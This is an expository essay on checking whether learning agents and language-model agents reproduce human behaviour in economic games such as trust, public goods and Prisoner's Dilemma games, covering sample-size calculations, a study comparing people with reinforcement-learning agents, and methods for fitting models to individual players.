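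Comparing agents with an average person can be misleading. If half of a group contributes everything and the other half nothing, an agent that always contributes half matches the average but behaves like no one in the group. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in repeated public goods games in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the first round, 14% contributed almost nothing, 28% almost everything and 58% something in between.

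Over the whole game, 21% of players were "Switchers", who often alternated between cooperating and defecting. Hausladen and colleagues interpret this as experimentation. But the Switchers' estimated chance of changing intention each round was 39–48%, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss, so some may have been confused instead. Switchers made up 41% of players in seven-round games and none in thirty-round games. A builder therefore needs human data from games of the same length as the agents' games, and should compare the whole distribution of human and agent behaviour. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) makes this comparison for language-model agents that never see the human data.

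### How many people a comparison needs

A builder can always train more agents, but doing so does not make a small human sample any more informative. The usual standard is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. At the 5% significance level, the number of people needed to detect a correlation r is approximately

N = 3 + (2.80 / z)², where z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

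The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the power. If r is 0.26, Thielmann and colleagues' overall estimate for social value orientation (SVO), then z is 0.266 and N is 114. Detecting a correlation of 0.14, their estimate for dispositional trust, requires about 400 people.

Testing for a pattern across games takes even more people. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.26 with cooperation in one game and at zero in another, and different people play each game. Showing that the two correlations differ requires about 225 people per game, or 450 in total. Finding a significant correlation in only one game doesn't establish a difference, because the two correlations may still be too close to tell apart.

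### People and agents in the same trust game

*Reinforcement Learning, Social Value Orientation, and Decision Making* (Duggins, Stewart and Eliasmith, 2022) is a good example of how to compare people with learning agents. Both played against the same software opponents, so differences in their behaviour can't be explained by differences between opponents.

The 198 participants, recruited online, played thirty trust games, alternating between investor and trustee. Each game had five turns. On every turn, the investor received ten coins, and the game tripled whatever they sent to the trustee. Participants earned 10 cents per game and 0.3 cents per coin. Their opponents reciprocated both generosity and greed, responding after delays similar to a person's. Some participants could profit by exploiting their opponents, while others would earn the most by being steadily generous.

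After the games, 115 participants said they had tried to achieve a high score for both players, and the researchers classed them as prosocial. The other 83 said they had tried to earn as much as possible for themselves, and were classed as "proself". The agents' reward was

own coins + a × opponent's coins − b × difference between the two

Duggins and colleagues gave every prosocial agent its own a and b, each picked at random and no higher than 0.5, while proself agents had zero for both. Some agents were DQNs, while others stored past experiences and valued an action by recalling what had followed it in similar situations. The researchers adjusted both kinds until the agents learned the best strategy against simple opponents, but did not fit them to the human data, which made it harder to produce a match by tuning.

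They then compared the last three games. Generosity is the share of available coins a player handed over, and defecting means handing over less than 20%.

| Prosocial players compared with proself players | People | DQN agents | Memory-based agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average generosity | +0.15 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Chance of defecting as trustee on the last turn | −16 points | −34 points | −22 points |

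Every difference is in the expected direction, but the sizes do not match. The SVO setting affected the agents' average generosity too little and their last turn too much.

A stricter comparison counted against the mapping. If the added reward captured SVO, prosocial agents should resemble prosocial people more closely than proself agents do. The team compared the full distributions of generosity and found that prosocial agents did not. Against greedy opponents, for example, prosocial people occasionally invested everything, then went back to investing nothing when they got little back, whereas prosocial agents kept investing small amounts. Many agents also returned more than half of their coins as trustee, which people rarely did.

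People settled on a strategy in about 15 games, while the agents needed 200 to 400. Duggins and colleagues suggest that people drew on knowledge they already had, whereas the agents had to explore at random. The memory-based agents changed their behaviour over time more like people did, but SVO made less difference to their generosity, so they matched the human trait less well.

The reward formula can also be used to predict when a trustee will return coins on the last turn. When the trustee is ahead, returning a coin costs the trustee one coin, gives the investor one and narrows the gap by two. Returning it increases the trustee's reward only if a + 2b is greater than 1. If a and b were drawn evenly from between 0 and 0.5, about a quarter of prosocial agents would meet this condition. The 34-point difference among DQNs is larger than this, so some of it may reflect incomplete learning.

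Three changes would make the experiment a stronger test. The first is to give participants the slider test before they play, because they described their aims afterwards and their answers may only summarise what they had done. The second is to vary a and b separately, which would show whether concern for the opponent or dislike of inequality produced the effects. The third is to add a role in which SVO should make no difference, such as the responder in an ultimatum game.

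### Fitting models to individual players

Newer studies estimate a model's parameters from each person's choices, then check what the estimates represent. In *The self-interest of adolescents overrules cooperation in social dilemmas* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 127 adolescents and 134 adults played 120 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a programmed partner they believed was human. The best of eight models had a forecast p that changed by different amounts after good and bad surprises, and an added reward ω for mutual cooperation.

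Cooperating in this game earns two points less than defecting, whatever the partner does, so the model favours cooperation only when p × ω is above 2. This means p must be above 0.5 when ω is 4, and above 0.8 when ω is 2.5. Adolescents cooperated less than adults after their partner had cooperated, and a lower value of either parameter could have produced this difference. The estimates suggest that ω explains it, because ω was lower in adolescents while p did not differ significantly between the groups.

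Two checks make this more convincing than a good fit alone. Wu and colleagues generated 100 artificial data sets from each model and confirmed that their method could usually tell the best model from the others. They also had participants rate the partner's cooperativeness every 15 rounds, and these ratings likewise did not differ significantly between adolescents and adults. The team describes p × ω as the reward for reciprocity, but this product also rises with the forecast, so the lower ω is better evidence about what adolescents value.

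People with the same forecast can also differ in how willing they are to act on it. Bellucci, Keramati and colleagues (2025), in *Willingness to trust is reduced by loneliness and paranoia*, fitted a model with a separate parameter, τ, for this willingness. An investor who sends s coins counts the loss as (1 − τ) × s and the benefit as τ × the expected return. If two investors both expect to get back 1.2 coins for each one sent, investing is worthwhile only for one whose τ is above about 0.45, so one may invest while the other does not.

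Lonelier and more paranoid participants had lower values of τ. This supports giving an agent two trust parameters, one for its forecast and one for its willingness to rely on that forecast. But with only 54 participants, the study had 80% power to detect correlations of about 0.37 or more, so its estimates need replication.

More parameters can make a model too flexible. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) describes people's choices with separate terms for self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt, and one version of its model has seven parameters. A builder who fits this many parameters should first check that the fitting method can recover known values from artificial data. Fitting the model to some of a person's games and predicting the rest is also a useful check.

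### Guidance from agent-based modelling

Social scientists have long faced the same problem with agent-based models, which simulate a society by simulating its members. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, recommend judging a model by its operational validity, or whether its output is accurate enough for its intended purpose. They distinguish internal checks, such as testing how sensitive the results are to each setting, from external checks against the world, and either kind can be subjective or objective. Many of the studies they reviewed of simulations with language-model agents relied only on subjective judgements of whether the agents seemed believable.

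These agent models can show that a mechanism is sufficient to explain a behaviour, but not that it is necessary, which is a reason to test a mapping against at least one rival explanation. In the trust experiment, the rival explanation is a general inclination to cooperate, and the game of Chicken distinguishes this from trust.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a procedure in which a simulation first reproduces established experimental findings and then generates new predictions. The trust experiment suits this procedure. Once the agents have reproduced the effect of fear, their behaviour can be used to predict that people who expect more cooperation will cooperate less in Chicken. If trusting people are also kinder, their kindness would counteract this effect. Experimenters could therefore measure each participant's SVO, then give them true information about how often previous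 players cooperated. If p works like a human forecast, selfish participants who hear that most players cooperated should defect more often than those who hear that few did.
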